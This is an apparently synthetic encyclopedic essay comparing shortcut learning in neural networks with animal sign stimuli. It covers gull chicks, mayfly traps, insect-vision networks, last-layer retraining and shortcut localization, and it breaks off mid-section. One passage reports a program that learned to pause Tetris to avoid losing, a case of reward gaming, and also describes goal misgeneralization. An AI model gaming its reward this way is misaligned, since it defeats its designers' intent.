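# Shortcut learning in neural networks compared with sign stimuli in animals

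## What sign stimuli and shortcuts are

A sign stimulus is the part of an object or scene that is enough to set off an animal's response to the whole. A shortcut is a decision rule in a machine-learning system that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have used the idea of sign stimuli since the 1930s. The term "shortcut" is newer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a group of failures that researchers already knew as "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect". Sign stimuli and shortcuts look similar from the outside. A gull chick pecks at a patch of red as if a parent were there, and an image classifier labels a photograph "cow" because the picture contains grass. Judging how deep the similarity goes is harder and requires some vocabulary from both fields.

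### Sign stimuli

Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz developed the idea of sign stimuli in the 1930s, mainly from work on birds and fish. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) reserved the term for the few parts of a situation that innate behaviour responds to. The animal may see and hear the rest of the scene, but the rest does not affect that behaviour. A sign stimulus is therefore specific to a response rather than to an object. A herring gull chick pecks at a coloured patch on its parent's bill and crouches when it hears its parent's alarm call, so one parent supplies different sign stimuli for different behaviours.

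The standard example of a sign stimulus is the red patch on the lower half of an adult herring gull's yellow bill. The chick pecks at the patch and the parent brings up food, according to the Swedish Museum of Natural History's *The herring gull*, and even a stick with a red spot triggers pecking. Tinbergen describes a test in which the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a bill in natural colours and one with the patch hidden by yellow paint. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the head without it. Two incubator-hatched chicks, with no parent to learn from, also favoured the red. Four chicks is a very small sample, and the 26 pecks show that a bill with no red on it still drew a fair number of responses. An Oxford University Press textbook still presents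 a pecking gull chick as a classic case, and in *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated and extended the experiments.

Goethe's test is a dummy experiment, which presents artificial models with features added, removed or changed to find which of them control the response. The releasing mechanism is whatever in the animal's nervous system detects the sign stimulus and sets off the response. Tinbergen inferred it from behaviour, arguing that each innate reaction depends on its own sign stimuli and so must have its own mechanism in the central nervous system. Ronacher (2019), in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, recounts that Lorenz pictured this mechanism both as a neural filter that lets a few relevant stimuli through and as a stored template for comparison with incoming messages. The term therefore covers two rather different mechanisms.

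Neuroscientists still use the term "sign stimulus", sometimes with a more precise meaning. *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* uses it for a cue that indicates the current situation, such as the presence of a threat, and distinguishes it from information that guides the movement that follows, such as which escape route is clear.

A releaser is a sign stimulus that evolved as a signal from one animal to another. Strictly, Lorenz used the word for the bodily structure or movement that produces such a stimulus, and he treated the stimulus as a key that unlocks an inborn response. Tinbergen reminded a critic that not everything that releases a response is a releaser. Gulls will sit on many rounded objects in place of eggs, so roundness is a sign stimulus for sitting, but eggs almost certainly did not become round as a signal. The red patch, by contrast, seems to be a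 releaser. Grass that leads a classifier to answer "cow" is more like the egg's roundness, because no process shaped grass to produce that answer.

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white bands at its end than at a parent's bill. A filter whose response grows with redness or contrast fits this result better than a strict template, which should respond most to an exact match.

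### Classifiers and agents

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a picture stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a category. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed transformation to the total and passes it to the next layer. The last layer gives each category a score.

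Training adjusts the network's weights, which start out random and produce useless answers. The training program runs the network on examples for which people have supplied the right answers, then computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's scores were. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

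The loss depends only on the network's answers, so a network that correctly identifies cows from the grass around them can have as low a loss as one that uses the animal itself. Grass is then a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but does not make it right. The intended feature, which many papers call the core feature, is the one the designers meant the network to use.

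A reward-trained agent is a network that picks actions instead of labels, such as moves in a video game. Its designers don't supply the right moves. They write a reward function, which turns the state of play into a number, and training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Sometimes the reward function itself is at fault. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose, instead of learning to play it. No cue was standing in for anything in that case. Goal misgeneralization is a separate failure, and it is the one relevant to sign stimuli. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to reach something other than what earned it reward in training. For example, an agent that had always found a coin at the far end of a level might still run expertly to the far end after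 someone had moved the coin.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a toy problem. They trained a three-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern, but its performance fell to random guessing on pictures in which position no longer went with category. Its answers had depended on the object's position and not, to any useful degree, on its appearance.

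Position and shape both fit the training pictures. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the work, three of the same researchers conclude that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer either. That is true as far as the pictures go, but the network's design can still favor one. In a fully connected network each pixel has its own weights, so a rule such as "add up the brightness in two corners and subtract the brightness in the other two" is easy to form. A shape rule is harder to build. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights all over the picture, would have ruled this shortcut out. So the shortcut depended on both the dataset and the network, and a different network might not have learned it from the same pictures.

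From this example they build a classification of decision rules into four nested classes, each one a subset of the class above it.

| Class of decision rule | What a rule must do to belong | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing | Answer "star" if the picture contains a white pixel (moons contain them too, so this fails even in training) |
| Training solutions | Give the right answers on the training pictures | Memorize every training picture with its label |
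| Solutions that pass a matched test | Also give the right answers on fresh pictures of the same kind | Go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by shape |
| The intended solution | Also give the right answers when conditions such as position or size change | Go by shape |

A matched test is the usual kind of test in machine learning. Researchers split one pool of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test pictures are new but come from the same distribution (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A model that has only memorized its training pictures fails this test, which is called overfitting, but a model that uses a shortcut passes. If *M* is the set of rules that pass and *I* is the subset of intended solutions, the shortcuts are *M* \ *I*, the members of *M* that are not in *I*.

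No number of matched pictures can show whether a network uses the position rule or the shape rule, because both rules give the same answer on every picture. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish them. The test must also change the feature that the shortcut relies on. Pictures with objects of random size would reveal a rule that counts white pixels but not the position rule, so a network that passes one such test may still depend on a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

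Geirhos and colleagues grant that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". For a network, the beholder is whoever designed or deployed it. A gull has no designer, so anyone who calls its pecking at a painted stick a mistake has to appeal to the pecking's function, which is to get food. Function seems a fair substitute for a designer's intention, but it is a biological notion that the definition of a shortcut does not use.

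### When a shortcut would be like a sign stimulus

Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcuts with cues that animals learn by accident. In one example, rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. Those rats learned their cue during an experiment, whereas a gull chick hatches with its response. Comparing shortcuts with evolved sign stimuli is a further inference that joins two literatures, and Tinbergen's account gives a reason for caution about it. He held that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli. He thought learned responses attach at first to the whole situation, down to minute details, and that an experimenter has to work hard to narrow them to one stimulus. If he was right, a shortcut is a learned rule that is as narrow as he expected innate ones to be.

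Any resemblance between sign stimuli and shortcuts must lie in how the cue controls the response. One feature, or a very few, would have to govern the output even when the rest of the object is missing, and the rest of the object would have to make little difference when it is present. The feature must also have reliably accompanied the object in the conditions that produced the detector, or the detector would have been no use there.

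Researchers test networks for this pattern in ways that closely resemble dummy experiments. A suppression test removes one cue, roughly as the yellow paint did on the gull's bill, and measures how far performance falls. A cue-conflict test combines two cues that indicate different answers, such as the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and records which answer the network gives. The cue that doesn't match the network's answer may still have some influence, and performance may fall only slightly after a cue is removed because another cue was enough by itself. Tinbergen similarly warned that if an animal still reacts without a certain stimulus, this does not prove that the stimulus has no influence.

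How alike the two phenomena are depends on five questions. Does one cue control the response, or do several? Does the cue work when the object is absent? Does an exaggerated cue get a stronger response than the ordinary one, as the banded rod does from gull chicks? When an agent goes wrong in a new setting, is it reacting to a cue or pursuing a goal? And what difference does it make that natural selection built the animal's detectors over many generations, while training fitted the network's to a dataset?

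The most literal view of the likeness is that sign stimuli and shortcuts are both simple detectors fitted to a past environment, and that they fail for the same reason when the environment changes. A rival view is that networks learn a broader set of features than they use, so a shortcut reflects which features the output depends on more than what the network has learned. A third view is that the textbook picture of sign stimuli was too simple, because animals often respond to several cues together.

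## The view that both are cheap detectors fitted to a past environment

The argument for the most literal version of the comparison combines research on how neural networks train with research on animals in habitats that people have altered. It has five steps.

1. A process shapes detectors by scoring their results in one environment. Natural selection does this through survival and offspring, and training does it through the loss. How a detector arrives at its response makes no difference to the score.
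2. In that environment a cue and an object nearly always occur together, as the red patch does with the parent gull or grass with cows.
3. A detector of the cue therefore scores almost as well as a detector of the object.
4. When two detectors score almost alike, the one that is easier to build tends to win.
5. The environment then changes, so that the cue turns up without the object or the object without the cue. The cue detector responds as it always did, and is now wrong.

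A detector that relies on a cue and ignores the object may lose little accuracy on its training set, as an example with invented figures illustrates. The training set holds 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 pictures of other animals, 50 of them on grass. A detector that labels every picture with grass "cow" is right about 950 pictures in each group, or 95% overall. A detector of the cow's shape reaches 97%, failing on some animals that are half hidden, so it gets only 40 more pictures right. If every cow is then moved to a beach and the other animals stay where they were, the grass detector misses all 1,000 cows and its accuracy drops to 47.5%, while the shape detector stays at 97%.

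With equal numbers of cows and other animals, the grass detector's accuracy is (*p* + *q*)/2, where *p* is the share of cows on grass and *q* is the share of other animals off it. This accuracy depends only on the animals' backgrounds, not on what a cow looks like. Real classifiers do fail on cows at the beach, as Geirhos and colleagues report, but their errors seldom fit this formula exactly.

This view depends mostly on the claim that the easier detector tends to win, but "easier" is imprecise. For networks, Geirhos and colleagues borrow the "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics, under which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". What counts as effort for a speaker depends on the anatomy of the speech organs and the language the speaker already knows, while for a network it depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. Stochastic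 gradient descent, the usual method, favours simple functions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the invented example, a network that relied on grass would misclassify only 100 of 2,000 pictures, so few pictures would push it towards using shape.

The review *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that when gaining experience takes time or energy or puts an animal in danger, its nervous system should come to rely on a few salient features. Seabirds, for instance, swallow plastic at sea because it gives off dimethyl sulfide, whose smell guides them to food. In a neural network, by contrast, "effort" refers to which rule gradient descent reaches most readily. No common scale measures both kinds of constraint, so the argument depends on evidence that they lead to similar detectors.

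A detector's misses and false alarms also seldom harm an animal equally. Prey that fail to flee from a predator may die, while prey that flee from a harmless animal lose only a little time. Selection can therefore favour a crude detector that gives many false alarms over a more accurate one, which helps the argument for this view.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, described an evolutionary trap as a situation in which the cues that organisms use to make a decision no longer lead to the usual outcomes. When the decision is about where to live or breed, the trap is called an ecological trap.

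Mayflies find water by its reflected light. Light reflected from a smooth, dark surface such as water is horizontally polarized, meaning that it vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane. Dry asphalt polarizes light in much the same way, and Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, reported that swarming mayflies are attracted to roads because the roads resemble water to them.

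*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes the process at a bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. Female mayflies fly upstream above the river before laying. At the bridge, many flew up to the lamps, then came down and laid their eggs on the road, where they died. By the end of a night, bodies and egg batches lay several centimetres deep under the lamps, and 99% of the bodies were female. To separate the cues, the researchers set up polarized and unpolarized lights of the same intensity over the river on four evenings and counted mayflies in 1,500 photographs. The polarized light attracted on average five to ten times as many mayflies as the unpolarized light.

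*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a test with a different mayfly that comes close to a dummy experiment. Smooth black plastic, which polarizes light strongly, drew the most landings. A matte black surface moulded from a rose petal, which polarizes light weakly, drew practically none, so darkness without strong polarization was not enough. At the Danube bridge, however, females kept landing on the layer of white bodies even though it cancelled the road's polarization, and they landed most densely below the lamps. Szaz and colleagues concluded that the brightness of the light mattered too.

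The case fits the five steps well. While water was almost the only large surface that reflected light this way, a mayfly that responded to the reflection did about as well as one with a fuller test for water. Then people built roads that reflected light in the same way. An adult *Ephoron virgo* lives for a few hours and dies long before its eggs would have hatched, so it has no chance to learn from the mistake of laying them on a road. Similarly, a trained classifier with fixed weights cannot learn from its mistakes until somebody retrains it.

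A shared cue and a changed environment do not always produce a trap. Dragonflies and damselflies are also known to approach polarized light. In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) put four trays beside streams, pools and a canal in western Mexico. Two were painted green and polarized up to about 80% of the visible light they reflected, and two had a steel base and polarized about 20%. One tray of each kind held water. At every locality, only some of the species present came to the trays. Of the four most common visitors, only one, a damselfly, seemed to prefer the green trays, and the evidence for this was marginal. That species normally perches on plants, so it may have been responding to the colour.

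The sample was small, and 130 of the 136 insects were males, which do not lay eggs. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that selection has already removed the attraction in some species, or that these insects also check other things, such as the depth, temperature or smell of the water. If they do, they either don't use the easiest detector or use it alongside others.

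### Small networks on a biting fly's task

Mayflies illustrate only the animal half of the argument. The most direct evidence for the whole argument would come from giving a network an animal's task and sensory signals and seeing whether it makes the same mistake. Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues did something close to this in *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?* (2023). They wanted to explain the flies' attraction to blue, so the link to shortcut learning is an inference from their results.

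Tsetse, stable flies, horse flies and other biting flies that are active by day fly towards blue objects. People use this attraction to target them with blue traps and cloths treated with insecticide, but researchers disagreed about its cause because blue things are fairly rare in nature. Some proposed that blue objects resemble the animals the flies feed on, others that they resemble shaded resting places, since woodland shade is slightly bluish, and others that the attraction is a by-product of sensitivity to polarized light. Santer and colleagues tested the first two explanations.

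They began with reflectance spectra, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They used 72 spectra from leaves and 72 from the hair and feathers of mammals and birds, and calculated how each surface would look in open light and in woodland shade, making 288 cases. Most of a fly's eye contains five classes of light receptor. For receptor *i*, the calculation first gave

*Q*ᵢ = ∫ *I*ₛ*R*ₛ*S*ᵢ d*λ* ÷ ∫ *I*_b*R*_b*S*ᵢ d*λ*

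where *I* is the light falling on a surface, *R* is the share the surface reflects, *S*ᵢ is the receptor's sensitivity, and *λ* is wavelength. The subscript *s* marks the surface in question and *b* marks the leafy background to which the eye has adapted. A value above 1 means that the surface excites the receptor more than the background does. The network received ln *Q*ᵢ for the five receptors, and nothing else.

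Each network had those five inputs, three hidden units and one output unit. The researchers trained one set of networks to classify cases as "animal" or "leaf", and another set to classify them as "shaded" or "unshaded". For each task, they randomly assigned 60% of the cases to training and 40% to testing, trained 100 networks from different starting weights and kept the best. They repeated this for 20 splits, which left 20 networks out of 2,000 for each task. On the test cases, the animal networks averaged 84.7% accuracy and the shade networks 99.8%.

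To find out how the networks worked, the researchers fixed one input at its median value, so that it carried no information, and measured accuracy again. This is a suppression test applied to a receptor instead of a picture. The animal networks' accuracy fell to chance whichever input was fixed, so they were comparing receptors with one another. Broadly, more excitation in blue-sensitive receptors pushed the answer towards "animal" and more in the green-sensitive receptor towards "leaf", though the balance varied between networks. The shade networks lost no accuracy when any one input was fixed, because they were using overall darkness, which every receptor registers.

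Both kinds of network then classified 11 fabrics from fly-control devices that had been in neither training set. Seven were blue, three black and one violet. In open light, between 75% and 100% of the animal networks classified each fabric as an animal. None of the shade networks classified any of them as shaded. The cloth therefore caused errors in finding hosts but did not confuse every small network with fly receptors, which supports the proposal that flies approach it as they would a host.

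The network can only classify a blue cloth as an animal or a leaf, so "animal" may mean little more than "unlike a leaf". Santer and colleagues point out that bark, dead vegetation, rocks and soil reflect light in the same general pattern as animal coats, so a fly cannot identify a host by colour alone and must need other signs, such as smell. They add that pollinating insects with no experience of flowers also tend to prefer blue, presumably because they too must pick things out from foliage. This fits the view that both the network and the fly use simple detectors fitted to a past environment. Comparing blue with green separates coats from leaves well enough in a green landscape, and it groups a blue cloth with the coats even though no coat in the training set was blue.

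The match between the networks and real flies is less certain. Field experiments have found that biting flies come most readily to targets that reflect blue but little green or ultraviolet. The networks' responses to blue and green fit this pattern, but they showed no strong sign that ultraviolet counts against a target. This is probably because neither leaves nor coats reflect much ultraviolet, so the networks could not learn about it from the training cases. Tsetse caught at coloured targets also tend to be short of food, as flies searching for a host would be. The agreement is only in direction, since the study did not use its networks to calculate how many flies a given cloth would catch.

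### Leaf, bark and the emerald ash borer

*Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles* (Santer and Akanyeti, 2025) applied the method to a family of wood-boring insects and took the comparison with real catches further. One member of the family, the emerald ash borer, has devastated ash trees in North America, and foresters monitor it with sticky traps. Green traps catch more of the beetles overall, but females make up a larger share of the catch at purple traps. Adults of both sexes feed and mate among leaves, while only females go to bark to lay eggs, so green traps may look like leaves to a beetle and purple traps like bark.

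The researchers collected 80 leaves and 80 pieces of bark from oaks near their university in Wales and calculated the signals these would produce in the receptors of three jewel beetle species. Two of the species have four known receptor types, and recordings from the third showed six. The networks had two hidden units and were trained as in the fly study. With all the receptors as inputs, they distinguished leaf from bark with over 98% accuracy. With only the blue-, green- and red-sensitive receptors, they did at least as well, at over 99%. Stronger green signals made the networks more likely to classify a sample as leaf, while stronger blue and red signals made them more likely to classify it as bark.

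The networks then classified three trap colours called YA Green, TSU Purple and Coroplast Purple. The table gives the percentage of the 20 best networks that classified each colour as "leaf". The results in brackets are for networks limited to blue, green and red inputs.

| Species whose receptors supplied the inputs | YA Green | TSU Purple | Coroplast Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chrysochroa mniszechii* | 100 (100) | 0 (30) | 0 (90) |
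| *Chrysochroa rajah* | 100 (100) | 5 (5) | 5 (70) |
| *Coraebus undatus* | 100 (100) | 5 (0) | 20 (30) |

Every network classified the green trap as a leaf, and most classified TSU Purple as bark, but their classifications of Coroplast Purple varied. With the receptors of *Chrysochroa mniszechii*, none of the 20 networks with four inputs classified it as a leaf, but 18 of the 20 with three inputs did. Both groups were nearly perfect on oak leaves and bark. This is a small but clear demonstration that detectors can perform similarly in one environment and still classify something new differently. The result is also relevant to the beetles, because Coroplast Purple reflects less red than TSU Purple and had attracted fewer emerald ash borers in an earlier field study.

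To test the networks' principle against trap catches, Santer and Akanyeti reduced it to a single ratio, *Q*_G/(*Q*_B + *Q*_R), the green signal divided by the sum of the blue and red signals. They calculated it for each trap in a set of published field experiments on the emerald ash borer and fitted curves to the logarithm of the average catch. With the receptors of *Coraebus undatus*, the curve for females was U-shaped. Catches rose as traps became more leaf-like or, to a lesser extent, more bark-like, and both the linear and the squared terms were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 and *p* = 0.004). The curve's lowest point is at a ratio of about 0.37, just below the value of 0.4 that divides the purple, blue and red traps from the green ones. For males the rise at the bark-like end was weaker, and with the other two species' receptors a straight line was adequate.

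That pattern follows from the leaf-and-bark explanation, and it goes beyond the general agreement in the fly study. But the curves describe existing catches, with a formula chosen after the networks had been examined, and the three sets of receptors did not include the emerald ash borer's own. A stronger test would be to build a trap in the green recommended in the analysis, which excites the green-sensitive receptor as much as possible and the blue- and red-sensitive ones as little as possible, and see whether it catches more beetles.

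### What the insect networks had to work with

Both studies assume that evolution, like training, moves towards an efficient use of the available signals, which is close to the first step of the argument. The agreement between the networks' errors and the insects' behaviour gives this assumption some support. The studies also illustrate how a detector that works on natural surfaces can misfire on an artificial one.

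These networks provide much less evidence for the claim that the easier detector tends to win. A fly network received five numbers for each surface, with no outline, movement or smell, and a beetle network received at most six. With so little input, they could hardly have done anything except compare colours or measure brightness. An image classifier, by contrast, receives a picture containing the cow as well as the grass, so we need to explain why training would produce a detector of the grass. The shade networks came nearest to having a choice, since woodland shade is both darker and slightly bluer than open light, and they relied on darkness. But the shade in the model was less than a twentieth as bright as the open light, so darkness was a much better guide as well as an easier one.

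## The view that networks hold broader features than they use

A network trained on pictures of cows on grass may learn a good detector for the cow as well as one for the grass, but the cow detector may have too little influence on the output. This is a serious objection to the literal comparison with sign stimuli, because that comparison implies that the better detector never develops. If training often produces the better detector, the claim that it tends to favor the easier one is at least incomplete.

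### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea by treating a trained network as two parts. All the layers except the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, called its features. With two classes, the last layer combines them into a single weighted sum,

*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

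and the network gives one answer if *s* is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that some features respond to the background and others to the animal. The weights then determine how much each counts, and a network with excellent animal features will still go by the background if the background features have larger weights.

Their main test case was Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 (95%) show a bird on the matching background, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The rest show 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would get 95% of the training pictures right and every mismatched picture wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four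 groups.

The method has five steps.

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the unbalanced training set. For Waterbirds, the researchers started with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others, so that their weights can no longer change.
3. Take a smaller set of held-out pictures with known groups. Keep every picture from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others, so that the background no longer indicates the type of bird.
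4. Run these pictures through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features. The fitting procedure, logistic regression, looks for weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, average the weights and test the network on new pictures.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to a set of celebrity portraits and, using the language model BERT, to two text datasets.

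| Dataset and task | Spurious cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

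The mean fell each time because it weights each group by its share of the training data. The spurious cue usually matches the label in that data, so using the shortcut raises the mean.

Because the earlier layers were frozen, the new last layer could use only information already in the features. A network that had misclassified a quarter of the group it did worst on therefore held enough information to classify about 93% of that group correctly.

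### Birds without backgrounds

Removing the background from test pictures gives similar evidence without refitting. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
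|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained on Waterbirds pictures that never showed a bird on the wrong background, and it did badly when tested on pictures that did. With the birds on grey, it did nearly as well as the network trained on balanced pictures, which a detector of backgrounds alone could not have done. It made errors on the wrong backgrounds because the background outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a full picture are close to the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone.

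They also reversed the task by training networks to name the background, with the type of bird as the spurious cue, and these networks relied on the bird. So networks do not rely on the background in Waterbirds simply because backgrounds are easier than birds, contrary to the simplest version of the "easier detector" claim.

A weakness of the Waterbirds evidence is that the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it may have learned its bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran further tests without that earlier training, including one on Dominoes, a set of pictures that each stack one small image on top of another. The top image is the spurious cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom image contains the intended feature, which is harder to distinguish. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress,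 or a car or a truck.

When the two halves always matched in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%, because they classified pictures by the top half even when the halves did not match. Yet a logistic regression fitted to their frozen features could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy in the digit and clothing versions, though not in the car-and-truck version, where the gap in difficulty was greatest. When the halves matched in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the features allowed nearly optimal accuracy in all three versions.

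The researchers also tried covering the top half with black, but they note that a network may treat an empty top half as a 1, because a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Any suppression test, on an animal or a network, can introduce a new cue in this way when it removes another. Plain grey cannot have pushed the answers far towards either type of bird, even though it might resemble water more than forest, because accuracy on grey was about 94% even in the worst group, and the groups include both types.

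Finding the bottom half in the features does not show that the network used it, and in the fully matched Dominoes it had no practical effect on the answer. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the networks used the bird but gave it too little weight.

### Where in the network shortcuts form

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in the weights a network assigns to its features, not in the features themselves. A later paper, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining*, reports that refitting the last layer improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. Balancing the groups therefore can't be the whole reason the method works. The paper first proposed an explanation based on neural collapse, a tendency for the features of each class to bunch together late in training, but its experiments did not support this. The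 frozen layers must still contain the intended feature for the refit to use it, but why the original last layer gave it so little weight is less clear than it seemed in 2022.

Refitting only one layer also has limits. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted one layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with altered textures, the share of its answers that followed shape rather than texture rose from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on such pictures gave 81%.

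Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for shortcut learning. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained one copy on clean data, in which the spurious cue carried no information about the label, and another on skewed data, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data while all the blocks adapted to one another. They tested all the networks on clean images, where relying on the cue causes errors.

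Two measures come out of the hybrids. If er(*A*, *B*) is the error rate of a network whose earlier blocks learned from data *A* and whose later blocks learned from data *B*, then for the earlier blocks

encoding = er(skewed, skewed) − er(clean, skewed)

forgetting = er(skewed, clean) − er(clean, clean)

Encoding measures how many errors disappear when the earlier blocks have not learned the cue, even though the later blocks still train on skewed data. Forgetting measures how many extra errors remain when the later blocks train on clean data but use the output of earlier blocks trained on skewed data. Tsoy and Konstantinov moved the line between earlier and later blocks one block at a time, which let them assign each block a share of the total damage.

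On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, in which the cue was present in nearly all the pictures.

| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Encoding of the spurious cue built up across the first five blocks, while nearly all the forgetting of the intended feature took place in the last two. Across the experiments, earlier blocks generally did most of the encoding and later blocks most of the forgetting, with no single block responsible for either. The exact blocks varied. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks did about 80% of the encoding of a watermark in the corner of a picture, but the fifth did most of the encoding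 of gender in portraits.

The last row partly supports Kirichenko and colleagues. When only the last layer of the ResNet-18 learned from clean data, about two thirds of the added errors went away, which would leave an error rate of roughly 7.5%. Across the four network designs in the study, the last layer's share of the forgetting on Waterbirds ranged from 67% to 80%. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for that share, since a last layer that gives the bird too little weight has not erased anything. But more than a quarter of the ResNet-18's forgetting was in the fifth block, which refitting the last layer cannot change.

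The encoding column is evidence that the last layer isn't the only cause of the added errors. A last layer trained on skewed data made almost none of them when its features came from cleanly trained blocks. It could learn the shortcut only if the earlier blocks had made the background easy to use. Changing either the last layer or the features can therefore prevent most of the damage, but changing the features worked better in this experiment.

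These were fairly small image classifiers, and the researchers built the skews themselves, so they knew exactly which cue to look for. The hybrids also trained as a whole, whereas last-layer retraining starts after the other layers have finished training. The agreement between the two studies is therefore an inference, although a natural one.

### How a shortcut can suppress the intended feature

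The order in which a network learns its features also matters. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the data, they recorded its scores for landbirds on land, using the full pictures, only the birds, and only the backgrounds. The background scores settled much sooner than the bird scores.

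Fazla and Hashemi also prove, for a simplified model, that the spurious cue dominates early in training whenever *β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) > *β*_c. Here *α* is the share of training examples in which the cue matches the label, and *β*ₛ and *β*_c are the strengths of the spurious and intended features. With a 95% match, as in Waterbirds, the spurious cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature. But they deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so nobody can check the condition just by measuring a photograph. Their proof also covers only the early stages of training and uses an approximation called the neural tangent kernel, under which a network's weights stay close to their starting values.

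LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the competition further, in a network whose features do change. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each either +1 or −1. The correct label is

*y* = −*x*₁*x*₂

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR. Neither number says anything about the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number, *x*₃, is the spurious cue. It equals the label in most examples and its opposite in a minority, whose share is *λ*. All the other numbers are random. A network can follow *x*₃ directly, so the shortcut is simpler in a precise sense: it is a linear function of the input, while the signal is quadratic.

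The network has two layers and starts from small random weights. Training goes through three stages.

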